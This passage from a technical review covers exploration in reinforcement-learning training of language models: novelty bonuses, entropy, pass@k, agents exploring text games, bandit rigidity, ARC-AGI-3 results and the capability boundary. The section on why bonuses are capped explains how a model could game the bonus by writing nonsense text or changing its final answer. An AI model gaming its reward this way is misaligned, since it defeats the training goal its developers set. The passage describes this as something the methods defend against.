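Here $R$ is the model's accuracy, $H$ is its average token entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the model and its training data. If $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.7$, accuracy is 43% at an entropy of 1 and reaches its maximum of 60% at an entropy of 0. On this account, accuracy rises only as entropy falls, so the model stops improving when its entropy reaches zero.

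The curve describes runs without entropy control, so it doesn't show that keeping entropy high would raise the limit. Later experiments suggest that high entropy is not enough. Cui and colleagues proposed two methods for restraining the updates that reduce entropy most. In a comparison in *LAD*, these methods reached average accuracies of 38.3% and 38.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.3% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, both did worse than GRPO at a single attempt. In *TGRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) added an entropy bonus to GRPO with a 14-billion-parameter model. A small bonus raised average mathematics accuracy from 67.0% to 67.8%, but one ten times as large lowered it to 66.7%.

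The narrowing also spreads to questions that the model hasn't solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* compared the answers that two models wrote during training with an equal number from the same models before training. The models in training solved questions faster at first but ended up solving fewer. They also gave fewer distinct answers to unsolved questions. Questions on which every answer fails produce no update, so the models had apparently become more repetitive on these by learning to repeat successful answers to other questions.

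### What can a program count?

Count-based novelty bonuses rely on repetition, but a language model almost never produces the same long answer twice. *CDE* first tried hashing answers into bins and counting the answers in each bin, but most fell into the same bin or neighbouring ones, so the counts hardly distinguished between them. Four methods from 2025 measure novelty in other ways.

The simplest is to count final answers. Even after many attempts, the untrained models in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* gave fewer than 50 distinct final answers per question on average. The bonus for an answer is a multiple of $1/\sqrt{N}$, as in MBIE-EB, where $N$ is the number of times the model has given that answer to the question. This bonus helped the models solve more of the training questions but did not consistently improve their test results. A verifier gives a wrong answer the same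 reward every time, so the model learns nothing by repeating it, yet the bonus still pays for the repetition. The researchers therefore tried two changes:

- Subtracting a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus while its count is below four and a negative one when its count is above four.
- Ignoring the history and penalizing repetition within the current group. If five of eight answers agree, each of the five gets a penalty of 4/8, while an answer that appears only once gets none.

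Comparing final answers doesn't reveal when two different methods led to the same result. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) use the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while reading text. They average the last layer's hidden states over an answer, compress the result to a short list of features (32 numbers in most of their training runs), and subtract the group's average. The bonus is the elliptical bonus without its square root, computed only from answers in the same group, with no record of earlier attempts. If the constant $\lambda$ in the formula is very small, and seven of eight answers have identical features while the eighth differs, the bonus is about 0.02 for each of the seven and 0.88 for the eighth.

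Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, do use the history, through the coin-flip method of estimating visit counts. A second copy of the language model reads each answer, and a small network attached to it estimates $1/N$ for the state at every token. The bonus for an answer of $l$ tokens is

$$B = \sqrt{\frac{1}{l}\sum_{t \in I} \frac{1}{N(s_t)}}$$

where $I$ is the set of tokens that pass a filter. The sum comes before the square root because $1/N$ stands for a variance, and variances of independent errors add up while standard deviations do not. If each of 100 tokens had a variance of 1, the standard deviation of their total would be 10. Adding the 100 standard deviations would give 100 and exaggerate the uncertainty of long answers.

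*CDE* needs no counts, because it uses the model's own uncertainty. Its main bonus is the average surprise of an answer's $T$ tokens:

$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A surprise bonus, based on the negative log of a token's probability, depends on which token the model picks, while an entropy bonus does not. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 whichever is picked, but the surprise is 0.11 for the likely token and 2.30 for the unlikely one. Unusual correct answers therefore get a larger bonus than routine ones, and mistakes get a smaller bonus when the model is confident than when it is hesitant. For PPO, which trains a second network to estimate values, *CDE* gives that network several outputs, trains them on different samples of the data, and uses their disagreement as the bonus.

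### How large are the gains?

The table compares training with each bonus to the same training without it. Gains are in percentage points. For final answers, it shows the repetition penalty at the end of training, and for *CDE*, the surprise bonus with GRPO. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems in each year's test set.

| What the bonus measures | Model and task | Gain at one attempt | Gain at many attempts |
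|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.1 to 3.1 | 1.4 to 4.8 (32 attempts) |
| Hidden states | Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | Limited losses with few attempts | 80 attempts match GRPO's 256 (AIME 2024) |
| Learned pseudo-counts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 1.7 | 2.2 (8 to 256 attempts) |
| Learned pseudo-counts | Llama-3.1-8B, database queries | 2.3 and 3.3 | 0.3 and 2.7 (16 attempts) |
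| The model's own surprise | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 2.4 | 6.6 and 3.3 (16 attempts, AIME 2024 and 2025) |

Some of the larger gains come from very few problems. With a novelty bonus based on learned pseudo-counts, the share of AIME 2025 problems solved within 256 attempts rose from 50% to 60%, a difference of three problems. On three of the six mathematics benchmarks, the same bonus slightly lowered the success rate when the model was allowed many attempts.

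The gains at many attempts also seem to come largely from preserving variety that training would otherwise have destroyed. This is clearest in the final-answer results, where the repetition penalty changes pass@32 by only −0.5 to +0.4 points relative to plain GRPO if we compare each method's best saved version instead of its last. Stopping GRPO early might therefore preserve about as much variety, although the version with the best pass@32 may not do best on single attempts. The gains at one attempt hold up better in this comparison. The repetition penalty is ahead of GRPO by 0.5 to 1.1 points, and the bonus with a constant subtracted is ahead by 1.0 to 2.5.

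The database results in *Count Counts* are more extreme. On Spider, a benchmark whose databases were not used in training, the model solved 94.6% of the problems within 16 attempts before GRPO training. GRPO reduced this to 82.9%, and adding the bonus raised it only to 85.6%. But training improved the accuracy of the model's single best guess from 69.0% to 74.7% without the bonus and 78.0% with it.

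The hidden-state bonus preserved variety better. Tuyls and colleagues found that a model trained with plain GRPO did worse than the untrained model when both were given many attempts, while a model trained with their bonus matched or exceeded it. The bonus-trained model's answers were also less probable under the untrained model, which they take as a sign of novelty. But an answer can be improbable because of its wording, so this is weaker evidence of new methods than the success rates are. Whether training can take a model beyond what it could originally do is a separate question, and the answer depends on how many attempts the untrained model gets.

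### Why do these methods limit the bonus?

A model can write odd text more easily than it can find a new solution. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets −1, and the surprise bonus is added in full. A correct answer might have an average surprise of 0.3, while a nonsense string of tokens that each had a one-in-1,000 chance has an average surprise of 6.9. The nonsense would total 5.9 and the correct answer 1.3. *CDE* prevents this by capping the bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the reward. With a cap of one third, the nonsense gets at most −0.67 and a correct answer always gets at least 1.

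The other methods have their own protections. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* excludes the tokens of the final answer from the update, so the model can't learn to collect the bonus by attaching a different number to the same reasoning. Tuyls and colleagues multiply their bonus, which is never more than 1, by 0.01. In mathematics, Zhang and colleagues keep only the 30% of tokens with the highest bonuses and drop those that stand alone. They also exclude repetition, rare characters and computer code, since the model can't run the code it writes. Finally, they let the bonus raise an answer's advantage from 1 to at most 1.5, or from −1 to at most −0.5.

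Without these limits, the bonuses did no better than plain GRPO. When Zhang and colleagues removed the filter for irrelevant text, average single-attempt accuracy in mathematics fell from 42.2% to 38.9%, below the 40.5% of plain GRPO. In *CDE*, a bonus kept at full weight throughout training gave the same average as GRPO, 48.2%, while one that started strong and then dropped in steps gave 50.6%. With the constant bonus, entropy kept fluctuating and the model never settled.

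Limits can also remove the bonus when the model most needs a new approach. Zhang and colleagues' cap is proportional to the advantage, so it leaves no bonus when all eight answers to a question fail. Tuyls and colleagues also give no bonus in this case, because they found that giving one hurt performance. This may be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If eight wrong answers differ only in their bonus, and seven of them are identical, the unusual one gets as large an advantage as a lone correct answer normally would, however small the bonus is. These two methods therefore don't remove the zero-reward barrier and can help only indirectly, by keeping the model more varied on other questions.

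The final-answer bonus stays active when every answer fails. In a test on 996 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all 512 attempts, training with the bonus solved more problems than plain GRPO did. This is the most direct evidence that a bonus can help a model find new solutions. But training on these problems didn't meaningfully improve scores on the test benchmarks, with or without the bonus.

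### Does a bonus treat only a symptom?

Several papers from 2026 try to preserve variety without rewarding novelty. *LAD* blames the goal of maximizing reward, which favours the most rewarding behaviour over other good ones. It trains the model towards a target distribution instead:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{A(x,y)/\eta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model before the update, $A$ is the advantage of answer $y$, and $\eta$ controls how strongly the target favours high advantages. Two methods with equal advantages grow by the same factor, so one that starts three times as common as the other stays three times as common. *LAD* raised average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks from 37.3% to 40.1%. On LiveCodeBench, it gained 1.1 points with one attempt and 0.7 with 16.

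*LAD* also includes a bandit experiment with 50 levers and three clusters of good ones. GRPO settled on a single lever, while the new method kept using all three clusters. However, GRPO's objective included a penalty for drifting from the old policy, which in theory gives both methods the same optimal policy. The collapse must therefore have come from how GRPO's training proceeded, which weakens the argument that its objective is to blame.

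Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, object that bonuses add a second objective, which designers must balance against the first. They train directly for pass@K. Each answer earns credit for how much it improves on the best of $K-1$ others, so a correct answer counts only if the others all fail. With $K = 8$, the other seven all fail 93% of the time on a question that the model solves in 1% of attempts, but only once in 10 million times on one that it solves in 90%. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the model to become more repetitive on questions it already answers well. Their method improved pass@256 in mathematics over an earlier method of this type by 5.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4% on a 3-billion-parameter one. The model still learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails.

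A third option is to vary the temperature. Raising it for all answers helped little in Lin and colleagues' experiments, where GRPO gained 0.5 points with a 14-billion-parameter model and 1.1 with a 32-billion-parameter one. Their method, TGRL, instead tests for each question whether the extra randomness is useful. The model writes one answer at a temperature of 0.3 and three at a higher temperature, usually 1.2. All four count towards the group's mean and standard deviation, but only the three higher-temperature answers produce updates.

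Suppose one of the three hotter answers is correct. If the cooler answer is wrong, the advantages of the hotter ones are 1.73, −0.58 and −0.58, which sum to a positive number. If the cooler answer is right, they are 1, −1 and −1, which sum to −1. So training favours the hotter answers as a group only when they do better than the cooler one. TGRL also gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities depend strongly on the temperature.

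| Average accuracy in mathematics | 14 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, low temperature | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| GRPO, high temperature | 67.0% | 66.2% |
| Mixed temperatures, equal weight for all tokens | 68.2% | 67.8% |
| Full method | 69.4% | 70.2% |

The method also improved results outside mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with it reached a pass@16 of 62.1% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 55.1% for GRPO. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with it succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 74.8% for GRPO and 80.4% for PPO.

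These results make it hard to argue that novelty bonuses are necessary. When the model gets one attempt per problem, the alternatives gain about as much as the bonuses or somewhat more, and they don't need a separate measure of novelty. But all three papers mainly compare their methods with standard and entropy-based training methods. Without a direct comparison on the same model and data, differences of one or two points between papers are weak evidence of which approach is better. The approaches might also work together, since a bonus could add variety that a pass@K objective then preserves.

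The evidence for the alternatives is also somewhat broader. The training experiments with the four bonuses used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and covered only mathematics, apart from the database queries in *Count Counts*. A related experiment suggests that stronger models might benefit more. Without any training, Tuyls and colleagues used their hidden-state measure to select varied answers from a large pool. This had no benefit or made results worse for a model with half a billion parameters, but for one with 14 billion it made the search for a correct answer over 50% more efficient on four tasks, including programming. It did not help when the answers in the pool were sampled at a high temperature, probably because incoherent answers also look novel.

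## How do language-model agents explore when they are told no goal?

In mathematics training, a model at least knows what question it has to answer. When a language model acts as an agent, for example by typing commands into a text game or operating unfamiliar software, it may have to find out how things work before anyone gives it a task. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested how well models do this. They put each model into three text environments without a task and asked it to learn as much as it could in at most 100 steps:

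- ALFWorld is a simulated household where the agent moves between pieces of furniture and picks up, heats or cleans objects.
- ScienceWorld has rooms with instruments and materials for experiments.
- TextCraft lets the agent gather raw materials and craft items from recipes that it has to discover.

For each environment, a program extracts a list of $M$ checkpoints from the game's internal state. A checkpoint is a place the agent can visit, an object it can find or an action that works there, such as opening a particular drawer. *Exploration Checkpoint Coverage* is the share of these checkpoints that the agent's trajectory $\tau$ includes:

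$$\text{ECC}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[c_i \in \tau]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the agent reached, observed or carried out checkpoint $c_i$, and 0 otherwise. This is a form of state coverage, and the program computes it by matching text, without a language model as judge.

After exploring, each model wrote a summary of what it had found. The researchers gave this summary to a fixed second agent, Qwen3-4B, and measured how much it changed that agent's success on tasks in the same environment. The table shows averages over the three environments.

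| Explorer | Steps taken | Coverage | Change in later task success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 9 | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43 | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 31 | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training with GRPO on task reward alone lowered coverage in both trained models, partly because they stopped early. In one household, a task-trained model ended the session with its first command, then wrote in its summary that it needed to explore. Coverage therefore depends on how long a model keeps going without a task as well as on how well it explores. But persistence doesn't explain every difference in coverage, since GPT-4.1 covered much more than Llama-3.1-8B in far fewer steps.

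Shallow exploration could make the second agent perform worse than no exploration. Ye and colleagues suggest that incomplete notes distract the agent more than they help it. When they limited exploration to 10 steps, even a model trained to explore produced notes that lowered success. Among the weak explorers, however, lower coverage didn't always mean more harm. Qwen3-4B covered less after task training, but its notes lowered success less. These differences are at most 2.2 points, so some may be due to chance.

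### Training models to explore

Ye and colleagues then used coverage as a reward. For every five attempts at a task, the model explored once without a task, and its reward for that exploration was its coverage. The next table compares this mixture with other training by average task success, both when each model starts the task immediately and when it first explores and takes notes.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, at once | Qwen2.5-7B, exploring first | Qwen3-4B, at once | Qwen3-4B, exploring first |
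|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Exploration only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Both | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

On average, exploring first helped only the models that had trained to explore. Training on both exploration and tasks also improved results when the model started the task at once, apparently because it taught the model to react to failure. In failed attempts, the model trained only on tasks had a repeated-action rate of 63.4%, compared with 24.9% for the model with mixed training. In one example, a task-trained agent that had to cool a mug kept typing the right command away from the fridge until it had used up its 100 steps. An agent with notes from a thorough exploration finished the same task in seven steps.

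The balance between exploration and task training affects performance. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B immediately solved 84.6% of tasks after training on tasks alone, 90.5% after training on the standard mixture, and 79.5% after training with five exploration attempts for every task attempt.

Unlike a novelty bonus, the coverage reward requires a list of everything there is to find. The designer of a simulated world can supply one, but nobody has such a list for most real settings. Ye and colleagues also trained and tested the models in the same three kinds of environment. They did test altered households, with objects in new places, containers that started closed, or extra objects that resembled the target. The model with mixed training had the smallest drop in performance there when it explored first, but these households differed only slightly from its training environments.

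### What do agents learn while doing tasks?

An agent can also learn about a place while it works there. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured this with a method called Task2Quiz. They built 30 text-game worlds with up to 20 rooms and chose tasks that together took the agents to every reachable room and object. Afterwards the agents answered a total of 1,967 questions about where things were, how the rooms connected, which key fitted which lock and whether a given box was locked.

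Task success was a poor guide to what an agent knew. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed 34% and answered 59%. Without extra memory software, the four models tested correctly answered 63% to 68% of the questions about locations, which an agent can often learn from a single look, but only 28% to 44% of those about hidden properties, which it has to test, for example by trying to open a box. Adding memory software lowered the overall quiz score in seven of nine cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that too little exploration limits agents more than poor recall does.

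It is hard to tell from the scores how much an agent explored. If an agent never tried the box, the correct answer is that it can't know, so an agent that explored little can still get full marks by admitting it. A wrong answer means the agent guessed, forgot or misunderstood what it had seen. The low scores on hidden properties could be the result of agents exploring too little and being overconfident, but poor recall may also contribute.

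### Why do models commit early?

Bandit tasks remove most of the need for navigation and memory, because the prompt can contain the results of all earlier choices. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model pass arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually settled on one agent within the first few of 50 rounds, often the worse one, and stayed with it. A rule like UCB1 kept testing both and mostly came to favour the better one. A few rounds provide too little evidence to tell the agents apart, as with the two levers earlier, which had the same odds.

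Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, asked DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 to choose 100 times between two planets, X and Y, that might hold gold. They did 200 runs per setting. When both planets yielded gold 25% of the time and the temperature was 0, the models chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. The models switched planets after only 3% to 9% of failures.

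This persistence didn't reduce the models' rewards, because the planets were equally good. When X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models collected nearly as much reward as an agent that always chose X. But they almost always tried X first, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have discovered that Y was better if it had been.

Raising the temperature can make a model explore more. If a model chooses X with probability 99.9%, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces this to 96.9%, so the model tries Y about three times in 100 instead of once in 1,000. But this exploration is undirected, so it doesn't depend on how little the model knows about Y, and it disrupts good choices too. At a temperature of 2, Gemini-2.5 switched planets after 32% of its successes, its average reward when X was better fell from 74 to 50, and about 2% of its answers were neither X nor Y.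 DeepSeek still chose the same planet after about 85% of its failures when the planets were equally good.

Wang and colleagues also fitted a simple learning model to the choices. When the planets were equal, each result moved a planet's estimated value only 9% to 22% of the way from the old estimate to the result. The language models then chose the planet with the higher estimate about as consistently as the fitted model allowed. This pattern mostly held when the temperature changed.

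Prompting agents to explore may not work either. In a larger test by Choi and colleagues, agents prompted to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than agents that picked partners at random. Results improved when an algorithm with an elliptical bonus picked the partners instead.

### ARC-AGI-3

The models in these experiments are at least a year older than the best current ones, and a benchmark from March 2026 shows how much has changed. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Models are told only that this is a game and that the goal is to win. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

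Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from earlier ones. Random actions almost never solve levels beyond the introductory ones, because the designers rejected levels that a random player would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. The foundation included a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed it.

The score measures *action efficiency*. If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions to complete a level on first meeting it, and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for the level is

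$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1. Reasoning between actions is free. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that needs five times as many scores 4%. The test stops at about that point. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores 0.

Scores rose from below 1% to near the maximum within eight months. The first row of the table comes from the foundation's launch results, the next two from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the September row from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November scores on the standard setup in two newsletters, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

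| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| Mid-year | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Mid-year | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

ARC Prize's *Results* page also lists 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. These appear to be each model's best score on either setup.

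In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. With low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one. A low score may therefore mean that the agent forgot what it had discovered and had to rediscover it.

Instructions also affect agents' scores. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports average gains of 1.4 to 7.3 points from encouraging the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty, after which a script resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal. This also used more computation, which may explain part of the gain. In a separate maze test, practising on seven tutorial mazes lowered the scores of agents built on GPT-5.5, so experience can hurt an agent that doesn't use it well.

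### Do high scores mean good exploration?

The score counts all actions together, whether the agent is looking for the rules or carrying out a plan. Suppose people typically need 40 actions for a level. One agent spends 30 actions finding the rules and 10 on a perfect solution. Another finds the rules in 5 actions but takes 35 to carry out a clumsy solution. Both score 100%, although the second agent found the rules six times as fast.

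The best models now need few actions to work out a game and complete it. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. Once a model understood how a game worked, it generally completed levels about as efficiently as people did. ARC Prize had expected models to need substantially more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

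Models may need little exploration partly because they can guess the rules. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) compared 144 successful human runs, in which players thought aloud, with successful runs by models in specially designed setups. People recognized 4% of the rules before seeing them in action, while the models recognized 7% to 11%.

People spent about 38% of their actions gathering information, whether or not they were also pursuing a goal, and models spent about 42%. In both groups, about half of these actions tested a specific idea. But people explored without any hypothesis in 41% of them, and models in only 11%. The true gap may be smaller, because another 36% of the models' information-gathering actions combined several kinds of exploration. The labels for these actions also depend on what people said and models wrote, which may leave out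 some of their reasons.

Agents guess the rules best when the rules are familiar. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This could be because it was trained on similar puzzles, but the results don't show what data Anthropic used.

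Action efficiency and checkpoint coverage also reward different kinds of exploration. An agent that tests every object before winning will have high coverage and a low efficiency score, while one that guesses the winning move can score 100% on efficiency after seeing very little. The first agent would be better prepared for a different task in the same game. Ye and colleagues come closer to measuring this preparation by giving each explorer's notes to the same second agent, although the result also depends on how well the explorer writes its notes.

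## What does a failed attempt show about what an agent can do?

GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the setup preserved its hidden reasoning, so most of its failures in the standard setup did not mean that the games were too hard for it. To interpret a failure, we need to separate three things that people call an agent's capability:

- *What the agent does now*: its success rate under the exact conditions of the test, including the prompt, the tools and the time limit.
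- *What good elicitation can bring out*. Elicitation means prompting, training or equipping a model so that a test shows the best it can do.
- *What the agent could learn* by exploring further.

The corridor agent that knows the route but still explores with ε = 0.1 succeeds in only 36% of episodes, though it would succeed every time without its random choices. A second agent, which remembers its failures but has not yet found the route, can't succeed reliably under any settings until it has explored further. In a test of three episodes, the second agent would almost always fail all three, and the first would do so about a quarter of the time.

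### How much does a failure rule out?

One genuine success proves that an agent can solve a problem under the conditions of the test. Failures can only limit how often it does so. If the success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest success rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

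| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% |

An agent with a success rate of 1.2% would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Anyone who can run 1,000 attempts and check the results may therefore be able to solve a problem that looks unsolvable after 256.

These limits apply only to the first kind of capability, because a different prompt or a longer time limit could change the success rate. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. All of them write out long reasoning before they answer. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from whether the model finished its answer within the limit. On problems where the trained models did better at the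 lower limit, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80% on the same problems, so most of their extra failures had come from running out of tokens.

Successes also need checking, since a model may guess correctly or a verifier may make a mistake. Yang examined 144 physics problems that the trained model had solved and the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. Only 3.5% of these apparent differences held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the existing ones.

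### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied what a model needs before repeated sampling can help it. Their answer is *coverage*, roughly the probability that the model already gives to good answers. (This is not the same as state coverage.) To define it, they compare the model $\hat\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi$ that answers well:

$$\operatorname{Cov}_N = P_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

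This is the share of the reference policy's answers that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to write. Despite the name, a lower number is better.

Suppose the reference policy always gives the one correct answer to each of 100 questions. The model gives that answer 5% of the time on 90 of the questions and 0.01% of the time on the other ten. The ratios are 20 and 10,000, so with $N = 100$ the measure is 10%. If the model makes 100 attempts at each question, it will solve nearly all of the 90, but each of the other ten only about 1% of the time. It therefore falls short of the reference policy by about 10%, which matches the measure. The researchers proved that this relationship holds generally, up to constant factors, for best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the best one.

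Reinforcement learning depends on coverage because training can only reinforce answers the model writes. On the ten hard questions, fewer than one in 1,000 GRPO groups of eight answers would contain a success. The theory is less complete here, and *The Coverage Principle* says only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary for methods like GRPO.

Coverage usually can't be measured directly, because calculating it requires the reference policy's probabilities. How well a model predicts the next token, the standard measure of progress in pre-training, can be a poor substitute. In a graph puzzle, the model's predictions kept improving while its coverage got worse. Researchers therefore tend to use pass@k with a large $k$ on problems whose answers they know.

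### Does training let a model solve new problems?

The *capability boundary* is the set of problems that a model can solve at least once, given enough attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning usually fails to expand it. They tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after training. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt per problem, but the base models (those without reinforcement learning) overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

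Guessing probably doesn't explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's answers to the 25 hardest school-mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. Raising the trained models' temperature until their entropy matched the base model's helped slightly, but they still fell behind, so a lack of randomness doesn't fully explain the gap.

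Several later results support this. Verma's handbook reports a 14-billion-parameter model whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points in training while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model failed when it always chose the most likely token, but solved after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts. In Yang's comparison, problems that the starting model failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points to the trained models' scores, after subtracting the reverse cases. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, so even this small figure may overstate what the models newly learned to solve.

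A model can learn to solve new problems even when the total number it solves falls, because the total combines gains with losses. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted gains and losses separately for a 7-billion-parameter model on 976 test problems. Before training, the model solved 711 of them within 256 attempts. After 20 passes through the training data, it had gained 38 problems and lost 152, four times as many.

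Some of the gains may also be due to chance. If the success rate on a problem hasn't changed, a single success is equally likely to occur in the test before training or the one after it, so one success after 256 failures is weak evidence of learning. The chance that five successes would all fall in the second test is only 3%, but only 3 of the 38 gains involved five or more successes, compared with 32 of the 152 losses.

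Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of eight would, at that rate, almost certainly succeed within 256. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256 but can make the model more repetitive. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. The model could learn from these problems because the training method gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 instead of comparing it with others in its group.

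A refined version of this method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. The gain was at most 0.4 points on three of them and 10 points, or three problems, on AIME 2025. These results are therefore better evidence that training can avoid losses than that it can produce large gains.

### A curriculum with some outside help

The largest gains come from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They ran three rounds of training on each of five models, and each round had three steps:

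1. The model makes 256 attempts at every training problem, to show which ones lie near its capability boundary.
2. The model learns from teacher-written solutions to about 20 of these problems. Half are problems that it solves only after many attempts, and half are just out of reach.
3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of problems chosen for their difficulty.

The curriculum raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the base models failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases, and the curriculum led to a success in 226 of them. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the models must also have failed in 38 cases that they had solved before. The difference between 226 gains and 38 losses is far too large to be due to chance.

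The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, so this result does not show that reinforcement learning expanded the boundary by itself. Some of the gains may also reflect better elicitation. One of the base models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, initially solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 problems on the first attempt. In Yang's study, smaller models of the same general type got 85% to 91% of their finished MATH-500 answers right. A tight token limit or a strict answer format could explain the low starting score. If so, part of what the model learned from the curriculum may have been how to finish and present its answers.

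### Agents that gather information

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) argues that training can do more for agents, because agents can use one discovery to make the next. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent can first look up the film and then search for the director's name. If the agent is allowed only one search, more attempts may not help. Zhai and colleagues therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most $T$ rounds of interaction. They estimate it with the same formula as pass@k, counting only successes within $T$ rounds.

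After GRPO training on 200 search questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made 64 attempts at each test question, with up to five searches per attempt. The table shows how many of 100 questions of each kind the model solved at least once.

| Kind of question | Before training | After training | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
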